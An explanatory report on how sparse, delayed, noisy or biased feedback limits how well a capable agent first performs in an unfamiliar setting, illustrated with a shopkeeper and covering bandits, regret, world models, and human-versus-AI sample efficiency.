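# Scarce and delayed feedback as limits on how well a capable agent first acts

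## The question and the basic terms

An agent in an unfamiliar setting must learn much of how that setting behaves from the results of its own actions. Those results can be few, late, or misleading. How well the agent does at first therefore depends on both its ability and how much it has had the chance to learn there, and the two are easily confused.

Suppose a woman who ran a larger business well takes over a neighbourhood shop. She is quick with figures and reads the previous owner's accounts in an evening. In her first week she raises the price of a bag of coffee from £4 to £5. Takings go up because the regulars buy it anyway. Over the next month, some of them start buying their coffee elsewhere, along with their bread and milk. By the time the drop in takings shows in her accounts, she has also changed the opening hours, dropped a supplier and repriced forty other things, so she cannot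 easily tell which decision caused it.

This can happen even if she was neither slow nor careless. Her *capability*, meaning how well she reasons, plans and learns in general, is high. Her *competence in the setting*, meaning how well she performs in this shop at this time, may for some months be lower than that of the previous owner, who was perhaps less able but had worked there for twenty years. Formal work on intelligence makes a similar distinction. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and classes the ability to handle a difficult problem immediately as "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill, and treats skill at a task as only the output of that process.

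Capability and competence in a particular setting are not entirely separate. Learning fast is part of capability, so a capable newcomer's competence should rise faster, and some of what she already knows will apply in the new setting. The question is how far rare, late or wrong results limit what a highly capable agent can first do in a new setting without serious errors, and how much of that limit reasoning and prior knowledge can remove.

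### The loop of action and feedback

In this report, an *agent* is a system that observes, acts and can change its later actions in response to what follows. The last condition matters most. A shop's automatic door observes and acts, but it would keep opening even if that drove customers away. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this condition the test of agency. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would have followed a different policy if its actions had different effects. A shopkeeper passes this test, as would a suitably built computer program, but the door does not.

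A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. "If the milk has two days left, cut the price by a third" is one part of the shopkeeper's policy. Her full policy covers every situation she might meet, even if she couldn't write it down.

The agent and its setting form a loop. The shopkeeper observes a half-empty shelf and a wet street, she acts, customers and suppliers respond, and she observes something new. *Feedback* is any part of the new information that bears on how well an action or series of actions turned out. Formal models usually reduce feedback to *reward*, a number that the agent tries to make large. For the shop, this could be the day's profit. In *Universal Intelligence*, reward reaches the agent through a separate channel, as a signal of how good its current situation is. A real shopkeeper has no such channel. She has to judge how well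 she is doing from the till, the accounts and people's complaints, and in the coffee story the first week's profit was a poor guide to whether the price was right. Reducing feedback to a number also loses detail, since a complaint about stale coffee shows her what to fix, while a £10 fall in profit shows only that something is wrong.

*Prior knowledge* is everything the agent knows before its first action in a setting. For the shopkeeper, it includes arithmetic, what she learned from years in another trade, and the contents of the old accounts, which she read before changing anything. For an AI model, it includes whatever the model retains from training and any documents it reads before acting.

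### Repeated choice with unknown payoffs

The simplest formal version of the shopkeeper's difficulty is the *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards are unknown. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic form in which the agent picks one option in each of a fixed number of rounds and receives a reward that varies by chance around that option's fixed average. The agent does not know the averages, and it sees only the reward from the option it picked.

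Pricing is a problem of this kind, and *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) traces the connection to work by the economist Rothschild in 1974. Each possible price is an option, and its average reward is the price multiplied by the chance that a customer pays it, which the shopkeeper does not know. If half of all customers would buy at £5 and three quarters would buy at £4, the average rewards are £2.50 and £3 per customer.

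She can learn them only by trying prices, including some that look worse. *Exploration* is acting to gain information, as opposed to *exploitation*, which is taking the action that now looks best. Without exploration, she could charge £5 forever and never learn that £4 pays more.

*Regret* is an agent's total shortfall, while it learns, against a stated standard. In the bandit problem, the standard is usually an agent that picks the best option every time. Suppose a shopkeeper makes an average daily profit of £60, £80 or £70 when she sells coffee at £3, £4 or £5 a bag. Over a hundred days, the best price would earn her £8,000 on average. If she tries each price for ten days and then keeps to the best, she earns £7,700 on average, so her regret is £300. This assumes that ten days are enough to tell the prices apart, which depends on how much trade varies from day to day. If she doesn't explore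 and stays at £5 throughout, her regret is £1,000. If she knows from her last business that £3 is too low to be worth trying, and tests only the other two prices, this prior knowledge reduces her regret from exploring to £100.

Regret is easy to misread for two reasons. First, the figure depends on the standard of comparison. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) defines regret relative to any chosen reference policy, and against a rival who always charges £3, the shopkeeper's £7,700 gives a regret of minus £1,700. Second, the usual standard is demanding. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general survey of the field, describes it as the best policy in hindsight, chosen with access to the true workings of the environment. Someone who reasoned flawlessly from what she knew on the first day would still fall short of that, barring luck. Regret is therefore not proof of bad reasoning, since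 it can result simply from being new to the environment.

Problems also differ in how much the agent learns each round. In the basic bandit problem, it learns only about the option it chose. The shopkeeper can learn a little more, as Slivkins points out for pricing in general. If a customer buys at £4, she can infer that the same customer would have paid £3, and if the customer refuses £4, she can infer that they would not have paid £5. An investor learns more still, because the movements of all the shares are public at the end of the day, including those the investor did not buy.

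### When choices change the situation

In a bandit problem, the agent faces the same choice tomorrow whatever it does today. The coffee story breaks this assumption, because the higher price drove away people who would have bought other things. A *Markov decision process* is the standard model for choices that also change the situation. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the setting moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. "Markov" means that the state has to include everything about the past that matters for what comes next. The shop's state would have to include the stock, the cash in hand and the number of regulars.

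The agent now tries to maximize a sum of rewards over time, so the best action is not always the one with the highest immediate reward. Charging 200 regulars £5 may bring in more today, but only 190 may return tomorrow. The model usually gives later rewards less weight through a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of waiting. With a daily factor of 0.99, a pound of profit 100 days away counts for about 37 pence. Given its objective, an agent with a very low factor would be right to charge the regulars £5 for the sake of today's profit.

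This model also helps show when capability can replace experience. If the shopkeeper knew all the probabilities and rewards, she could calculate a good policy without trying anything out, even if the calculation were hard. A newcomer doesn't know them, so she has to learn whatever she can't work out from prior knowledge by acting or watching, which makes the quality of the feedback important.

### Four ways feedback can fail

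Feedback is *sparse* when it follows few of the agent's actions. A chess player makes forty moves and gets only a win, a draw or a loss as feedback on all of them. That feedback is sparse, but it is about as reliable as feedback can be.

*Delayed* feedback arrives after the agent has had to make further decisions. In a hotel shower with a long run of pipe, for example, a guest turns the tap, feels no change, and turns it further. A few seconds later, the heat from both turns arrives at once. The guest's feedback is continuous and accurate, but it always reflects an earlier setting of the tap. Delay also creates the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out which of many earlier actions caused a result, as the shopkeeper had to do when her regulars left.

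*Noisy* feedback contains errors that cancel out over many observations. If the reading on a kitchen scale varies by a few grams in both directions, the cook can weigh the flour ten times and take the average. A shop's takings on a single day are noisy because they depend on the rain and on who walks past.

*Biased* feedback contains errors that point the same way, so they do not cancel out. If customers rate the service on a screen at the till while the shop assistant watches, most will be generous. Hundreds of ratings may arrive, each within seconds, but averaging them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish random from systematic mismatches between what people learn from and what they later have to judge, and note that a larger sample might not help where both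 occur.

Any one of these four failures can occur without the others. A chess result is sparse but reliable, and a rating at the till is quick and plentiful but biased. Sparsity and delay can easily occur together, as they do for the opening moves in chess, but they are separate failures. A supervisor who opens one parcel in fifty and comments on the spot gives sparse feedback without delay, while the shower gives delayed feedback that is not sparse. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More observations reduce noise but not bias. Waiting overcomes delay, if the agent is able to wait, but it does not provide feedback on each move of a chess game.

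Sparse feedback can also be biased. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager who hires people based on a test and later sees only how the high scorers perform. The manager gets no feedback on the rejected candidates, who scored lower, so the remaining feedback gives a biased picture of how well the test works. Hiring more people by the same test will not correct the bias.

### Errors that cannot be undone

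An *irreversible error* is a mistake after which the agent cannot regain its earlier prospects. It is listed separately because it concerns the harm done while learning, not the quality of the feedback. Suppose the shop's largest customer is a hotel, and the shopkeeper tells its manager that prices will rise by a third. That afternoon the manager signs a ten-year contract with a rival. The shopkeeper's feedback is prompt and accurate, but it comes too late to help her keep that customer. Learning theory calls the resulting state a trap, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the word for cases in which the agent gets caught and cannot recover. Overpricing coffee is a reversible error if the regulars return when the price comes down. The shopkeeper loses some sales in the meantime, but she can still use what she learned.

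### Learning in the weights and learning in context

An AI model running the shop can learn from the shop's results in two ways. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Engineers can change the weights by training the model further on the record of prices and sales, which is called *fine-tuning* if the model has already had its main training. Or they can include the record in the model's input, its *context*, before each decision. This allows *in-context learning*, which is learning within one session from what has been observed, with the weights unchanged. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes the two as separate channels for the same data, one that writes the data into the weights and one that computes a temporary memory from the context.

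According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent that learns from reward is taking the second route if its performance improves as information about the task builds up in its context while its weights stay fixed. A model that tries charging £5, reads in the log that sales fell, and goes back to £4 has learned from the shop in this way. Charging £4 because the owner left a note to do so doesn't qualify, since the model is only following an instruction. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) also counts summaries and stored notes from earlier episodes as context, so lessons can outlast a session if the system saves them and feeds them back in. The paper also stresses that context can go stale. For example, a log of December's sales is a bad guide to January, and the model has to notice this.

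Results about fine-tuning do not reliably apply to learning in context, or the reverse, even when the data are the same, though people often quote them as if they did. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, report that models can generalise more flexibly from material in context than from fine-tuning on it. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning does better for most models when the test stays within the artificial language they were taught. The same caution applies to *sample efficiency*, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A network may need millions of games to train its weights, but we cannot infer from that number how many days of sales the trained model would have to read before it priced the coffee sensibly.

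## How much experience people and AI systems need to learn

To measure sample efficiency, we choose a task, a level of performance and a unit of experience, then count how many units a learner needs to reach that level. If one cook makes a decent omelette after 10 attempts and another after 40, the first is four times as sample-efficient at making omelettes. Researchers often fix the amount of experience instead and compare performance. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares game-playing programs by their scores after the same small number of moves.

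How much experience a system needs depends on whether we count real moves, simulated moves or positions replayed in training. EfficientZero, the program that Ye and colleagues built, made 100,000 real moves in each game, which is about two hours of play. Before each real move it simulated 50 possible ones, or 5 million in total. During training it also drew 120,000 batches of 256 stored positions from that play. That is about 31 million draws, so it reused each real move about 300 times on average.

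Whether to count imagined trials along with real ones depends on why we are counting. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing some 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 of those games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still want to know about the 40 million, because they show what kind of learner it is. For the shopkeeper, though, the number of real price changes matters most, because only real changes can drive away customers.

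For language models, experience is also measured in two other units. One is the *token*, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Developers use tokens to measure *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge text collection, and the most quoted comparison between people and AI uses them too. The other unit is the number of examples or actions a trained model needs within one session. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar games, counts a player's actions on a first run.

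### Words heard and tokens read

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million words by adulthood. The strongest AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a gap Patel calls "close to a million fold difference".

The first figure is about right. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, which gives 210 million words at 2,000 words an hour. The ratio depends on the size of the training collection. Twenty trillion tokens is 100,000 times 200 million, and a million times would take 200 trillion. An essay on the forum LessWrong lists the training collections of several open models, which run from about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times a person's words. So a hundred thousand to a million is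 a fair range, with Patel's phrase at the top of it. Converting words into tokens would lower the ratio by perhaps a quarter, which hardly matters here.

A more serious problem is that the comparison doesn't hold performance fixed. A leading model can write software in dozens of programming languages and discuss tax law in Portuguese, which no 18-year-old can do. According to the same essay, even the language models of 2022 predicted the next word better than people do. The ratio therefore compares how much each learner took in, even though the two learned different things.

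Patel's second argument partly avoids this problem because it concerns skills that a model learns after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of specialists per skill to write worked examples and marking schemes, even for tasks like turning old documents into polished Word files. Patel notes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. In the next phase of training, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

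This is better evidence, but it only shows how many examples companies use. A company that can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions has little reason to find out how few would have been enough. AI systems could need well under the number they are given now, but it would have to be very far under to match what a person needs.

### Would a bigger model need less data?

The human brain has at least 100 trillion connections between neurons, and Patel puts the largest current models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Larger models need less data to reach a given level, so perhaps people learn from less because their brains are bigger. Patel rejects this explanation using a formula from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, after the model its researchers trained:

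L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for any model, since nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the extra error from having a finite model, and the third is that from having finite data. A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

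The cost of training is roughly proportional to N times D. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must use about 1% less text. The larger model lowers the size term by 0.34% of its value, and the lost text raises the data term by 0.28% of its value. At the best split of the budget, these two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a, or 0.82, times the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Because the data term shrinks only as D^b, the model can then manage with less data by a factor of

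(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to 10. Infinite model size would reduce a gap of 100,000 to about 12,000. The result doesn't depend much on the exact exponents, since setting both to 0.35 gives a factor of about 7.

The result depends on the starting point, and the calculation assumes a developer who has split the budget in the best way for training. Developers actually use much more text for a model of a given size, because smaller models are cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, put the excess at up to 100 times. In such a model, the data term is already small and most of the removable error comes from the model's limited size, so extra parameters would help more. A hundredfold excess of text divides the data term by 3.6. The size term is then three times as large as the data term, and the same reasoning gives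 a saving of about 140 times instead of 8.5. This weakens Patel's argument but doesn't overturn it, because dividing a gap of 100,000 to a million by 140 still leaves a factor of 700 to 7,000.

All of this extends the formula far beyond any model yet trained. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues tried a modest version of the experiment by spending more computation on a fixed set of text. At first, adding parameters and repeating the text made models *overfit*, fitting their training text too closely and doing worse on new text. The researchers had to raise weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, to 30 times the usual level. The loss then fell steadily as models grew. Larger models can therefore learn somewhat more from the same text, but the training method has to change as they grow.

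### Better text and better training methods

Improvements in the training method alone could also have shrunk the gap. Patel and Han tested how much the method has improved. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public text collection and one published training recipe, meaning the network's design and training settings. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The oldest text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had voted up, while the newest came from the whole web, with a trained filter to pick out the useful pages.

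At the largest compute budget Patel and Han tested, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text let a model reach the same score with 12.0 times less computation. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced computation by a factor of 3.7. They report that text and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the 44 times that multiplying the two factors would give.

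These savings are in computation, and the saving in data is smaller. When a developer uses less computation and divides it well between model size and training text, both shrink by roughly similar proportions. A 3.7-fold saving in computation therefore means about a twofold saving in text. If the small models are a good guide, six years of better training methods have reduced a gap of at least 100,000-fold by a factor of about two.

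Small models may be a poor guide to large ones. Some improvements only help large models, as Patel and Han acknowledge. They add that work on recipes was mainly valuable for making very large training runs possible, which their experiment could not show. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. A forum comment, *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, quotes a study of the years 2012 to 2023 that attributes most of its measured gains to changes whose benefit grows with scale. That leaves a factor of only about 3 for data selection and everything else. However, the study measured models' loss on a text collection, and the benefit of better text is more likely to show up in question answering.

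Byrnes reached a figure closer to Patel and Han's by a different method. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that model-side improvements since 2018 have raised training efficiency less than 10-fold, excluding the adoption of the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use. Nobody in this dispute claims that recipes have come close to removing a 100,000-fold difference in data. Patel says the AI companies hope their own models will find a better way of learning.

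### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

Much of the gap between how much experience people and AI systems need may come from comparing learners with different starting points. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours. The teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, distance and other people, whereas a new neural network starts with random weights.

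Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players weren't told the goal. The researchers also made several redrawn versions, each without a familiar cue but with the same layout and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version.

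| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unfamiliar sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous things look pleasant, and the reverse | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the filled space, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
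| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects are gone | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Very general knowledge helped players most. Losing the idea that distinct things are worth investigating, or that similar things behave alike, hurt them more than not knowing what a key is for. With every cue removed, they wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, which suggests 20 minutes understates the difficulty.

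To check whether harder-looking pictures are simply harder for any learner, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a simpler game to a program that learns from reward and starts with no knowledge of the world. It needed about 4 million actions for the ordinary version, while people had needed about 3,000. Removing the meaning of objects or hiding them among decoys made no significant difference. The program took nearly twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. This was probably because its network had a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

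That last result bears on Patel's argument against the idea that people learn efficiently because evolution did our pretraining for us. He points out that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, only 1 or 2% of which codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution can't have handed down anything like a trained network. But a useful assumption can be very short. The assumption that things that look alike behave alike takes up a few lines in a network's design, and the program took twice as long to learn without it.

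Prior knowledge doesn't account for everything in this experiment. At the pace of the simpler game, 20 minutes of play comes to about 60,000 actions, far fewer than the program's 4 million on an easier task. These players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow means left, and they may also have learned faster from each mistake. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

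Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues made another small game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Counting what a child sees

Another objection to the 200-million-word figure is that children don't learn from words alone. The LessWrong essay estimates how much data the eyes send to the brain, assuming about a million nerve fibres per eye, each carrying 10 bits a second. It adds only a little for the second eye because both eyes see much the same scene. By this estimate, a child has received about 300 terabytes by age 12, which is more than the model received, since 40 trillion tokens of text take up about 80 terabytes.

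Patel also included the senses and estimated tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still far below a model's training text. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand because they treat repetition differently. The signal leaving the eyes would fill about 750,000 tokens a second at the usual storage size per token, while Patel's figure works out to at most several hundred. The first number is probably too high because much of what the eyes send is repetitive, but nobody knows how much of the signal a child learns from.

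Patel and Byrnes both respond by pointing to people who lack a sense. Byrnes estimates from memory that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind and deafblind people are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in fewer than 200 million words and do fine.

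This seems to me a strong reply to the argument about terabytes of data. If removing 99% of the data leaves general intelligence intact, the quantity can't be what produces it. The reply is weaker against the broader point about starting knowledge. A blind child still handles objects, drops them, moves around and gets answers from other people, and that experience may teach most of what sight would have taught about how the world works. Byrnes also argues that anyone who counts what a child sees should count the images and video in a model's training too.

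### Learning within a session

If an adult's childhood counts as preparation, a language model's pretraining should too. The fairer test would then give both something new and measure how much experience each needs to learn it. Judged informally, current models do well at this. According to the LessWrong essay, they can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading its manual once.

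Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, ran such a test with games. They had records of 32 people learning small grid games in which every object was just a coloured square, so the players had to work out the rules by acting. The researchers gave the same games, as text, to eight language models that reason at length before answering. The models learned only in context, from the record of play. For comparison, the researchers trained two programs on the games from scratch, including *EfficientZero V2* (2024), a successor to EfficientZero.

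The language models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while the programs that trained from scratch needed orders of magnitude more. This is the clearest evidence that the enormous ratios describe how models acquire their weights and are a poor guide to how quickly a trained model learns something new.

The match with people is not exact. People solved 75% of the levels, while the models solved between 11% and 65%. The counts of steps to a first win leave out levels that a model never won, which favors the models because those were the levels they found hardest. However, a model had to win each level twice in a row before it saw the next one, whereas people moved on after a minute, so one difficult level could keep a model from reaching any later ones. The models also had a prompt with general hints about such games, and it is unknown how many similar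 games were in their training data. They were open models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

After a first win, people typically needed 32 steps to win the same level again. The language models needed between 45 and 88, often because they repeated their first winning route, including its detours. The largest models mostly avoided repeating it this way.

### Practising in a learned model

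A learner can also reduce the real experience it needs by practising in a learned simulation. In *model-based* learning, an agent first acts for a while and records what happens. It then trains a network, called a *world model*, to predict the next observation and reward after a given action. The agent can then try thousands of actions inside the world model and use the predicted results to improve its policy. From time to time it returns to the real setting to collect new observations, which correct the model's mistakes. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that the agent uses real interactions only to build the model, and that the trial and error requires none.

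EfficientZero's results in 2021 supported this approach. The program was tested on Atari 100K, which gives a program 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, to learn each of 26 old video games. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a person with two hours of practice is 100%. EfficientZero's mean score was 194% and its median 109%, and it beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. DQN, the best-known earlier program, had reached a similar level with 500 times as much play.

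The program needed less experience partly because it received richer feedback. Reward is a single number, and in many games it is zero for long stretches. Ye and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict its own internal description of the next screen, which consists of at least several hundred numbers. The program could then learn from every move, whether or not the move scored. Without this prediction task, the mean score fell from 194% to 88%.

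Later programs have made smaller gains. According to the LessWrong essay, EfficientZero V2 has a mean score of 243% and a median of 129%, and beats people in 15 games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110% from one world model that covers all 26 games. Programs without a world model now score nearly as well as people. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports 96% for five networks that pool their estimates, 84% for one of those networks alone, and 72% for a single network about as large as the five combined. These three figures use a stricter average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

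These methods use more computation so that they need less real experience. The five networks needed about eight times as much computation as one. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that a program called DreamerV3 took a little over 4 hours to learn a single Atari game on one graphics card, while DIAMOND, which has a different kind of world model, took about 150 hours. Both had the same two hours of play to learn from.

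An agent can build its world model from people's experience. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a program called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play in Minecraft, a game in which players dig for materials and craft tools. It practised only inside its world model and did not play the real game until the test. It then made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%. An experienced person takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The world model learned mostly from watching. A version trained on all the video, but with the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours of it, predicted the effects of actions nearly as well.

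Dreamer 4 had no experience of its own, but it played the early stages of the game competently from its first live move. It got as far as a stone pickaxe in over 90% of its games. The diamond figure shows how quickly its success rate fell over a long chain of steps.

One reason is that errors in a world model build up. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, describe objects that duplicate themselves, vanish or turn into something else as the model imagines more of a game. Their fix lets the model copy parts of the previous frame instead of redrawing everything. With it, their program earned 72.5% of the available reward in Craftax-classic, a survival game, compared with 65.0% for human experts. The experts scored higher, 50.5% to 35.6%, on a measure that gives more weight to rarely achieved goals.

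A world model is also unreliable about things missing from its data. In Private Eye, one of the 26 Atari games, the player must search a large area for widely spaced rewards. The human score is about 70,000, while EfficientZero scored 97 and EfficientZero V2 about 100. The shopkeeper faces the same limit when she imagines raising her prices. If neither she nor anyone she has learned from has seen regulars leave over the price of coffee, she will probably imagine hers staying.

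## Sparse feedback and the cost of exploration

When an agent cannot infer something from prior knowledge or practise it in a model, it must learn it by trying. How long this takes depends largely on the feedback it gets after each attempt.

A lock that opens after ten correct moves in a row, with five possible moves at each step, has 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible sequences. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens at the end, an agent that tries sequences at random will need about 9.8 million attempts on average. An agent that never repeats a failed sequence will need about half as many. Cleverness doesn't reduce the number further unless the agent knows something about how the maker chose the code, because each failure rules out only one sequence.

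Now suppose that after each failure a light shows the first wrong step. If the light shows step one, the agent changes its first move. It can fail at most four times on that step, since the fifth option must then be right. The same is true of the other nine steps, so the agent needs at most 41 attempts to open the lock (40 failures and one success), and 21 on average.

Both locks give one reward, at the end. They differ only in what the agent observes along the way, and that observation cuts the number of attempts from millions to a few dozen. Counting rewards can therefore mislead us about how hard a setting is to learn. A programmer whose code crashes has no reward yet, but the error message usually names the line. *R³L* (2026), a paper on a training method for language models, points out that environments often return such messages, while common training methods use only the final score.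 In R³L, the model diagnoses its error in words and starts again from the point of failure, much as the agent does with the light.

### How much a verdict can teach

Information theory gives a way to measure this. An outcome that had probability q carries −log2 q bits, so surprising outcomes carry more. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p)

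An attempt with probability p of success yields an average of 1 bit of information at p = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01 and about 0.011 bits at p = 0.001. At p = 0.001, a success would provide about 10 bits, but the agent needs a thousand attempts on average to get one, and it learns very little from each failure because it already expected to fail. A first attempt at the lock yields about 2.5 millionths of a bit without the light and about 0.9 bits with it. The whole code contains about 23 bits.

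The philosopher Toby Ord applied this measure to language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Ord estimates that each token of text in pretraining carries about 3 bits that the model could learn. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a checker passes or fails its answer, so it receives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that the model writes a million tokens for that one bit. By these figures, pretraining offers about 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning in the first case and 3 million times as much in the second.

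These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord stresses, and they describe the models of 2025. Scores for partial success could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. But one bit per attempt is a high estimate, because it assumes the model succeeds half the time.

Dwarkesh Patel expands on this last point in a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast. How much a model can learn from a given amount of computation equals the number of attempts it can make times the bits per attempt. Long tasks reduce the number of attempts, and low success rates reduce the bits per attempt. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right answer, seeing that answer would give it 10 bits, almost 900 times as much as a pass-or-fail verdict on its own attempt. Patel also argues that each tenfold rise in the success rate, such as from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, takes roughly the same computation.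 A model that starts out weak therefore spends most of its training at success rates so low that verdicts carry almost no information.

In practice, failed attempts may carry no information. A common training method has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) explain in *POPE* that if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the update to the weights is exactly zero. They gave a small language model 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

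### Few bits, but useful ones

Some bits are much more useful than others. Much of what a model could learn from web text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board (Ord's example), but whether an attempt at the task worked is nearly always relevant.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Reinforcement learning raised its score from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. They argue that a worked solution mixes what matters with a lot that doesn't, and the model can't separate the two. A reward is a single bit, but over many attempts the irrelevant differences average out and whatever goes with success remains.

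However, this model could already solve three quarters of the problems, so it had most of the skill to begin with, and each verdict carried about 0.8 bits. The researchers also suspect that it had seen similar problems in pretraining. The result fits Patel's reply to the objection that the valuable bits are available only over a small part of the range of success rates. An agent that starts out nearly competent can improve a great deal from a few verdicts, while one that nearly always fails will have to wait for an informative verdict unless it chooses its attempts well.

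### Choosing what to try

The simplest way to explore is *random deviation*. The agent usually takes the action that currently looks best, but some of the time, say one time in ten, it picks at random. This works in a bandit problem, though inefficiently. Ignoring constant factors, its regret over 10,000 rounds grows to about 460, against 100 for better methods. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that it does far worse on a lock with two moves per step, where regret grows exponentially with the number of steps because the agent has to guess all the remaining moves at once.

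This can happen even if the agent sees where it went wrong. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) analyses Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimate of future reward for every action in every state. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay there until the first complete success, because every failed path earned zero and the method never uses the light that the agent passes each time.

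Random deviation works in some settings. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) derives conditions that limit how much experience it needs, and *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) lists Atari games, such as Boxing, where it is enough for a high score. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), language models still explore mainly by choosing each token partly at random. When Qu and colleagues rewarded their model for varied choices, its output became increasingly random, but it solved hardly any more of the hard problems.

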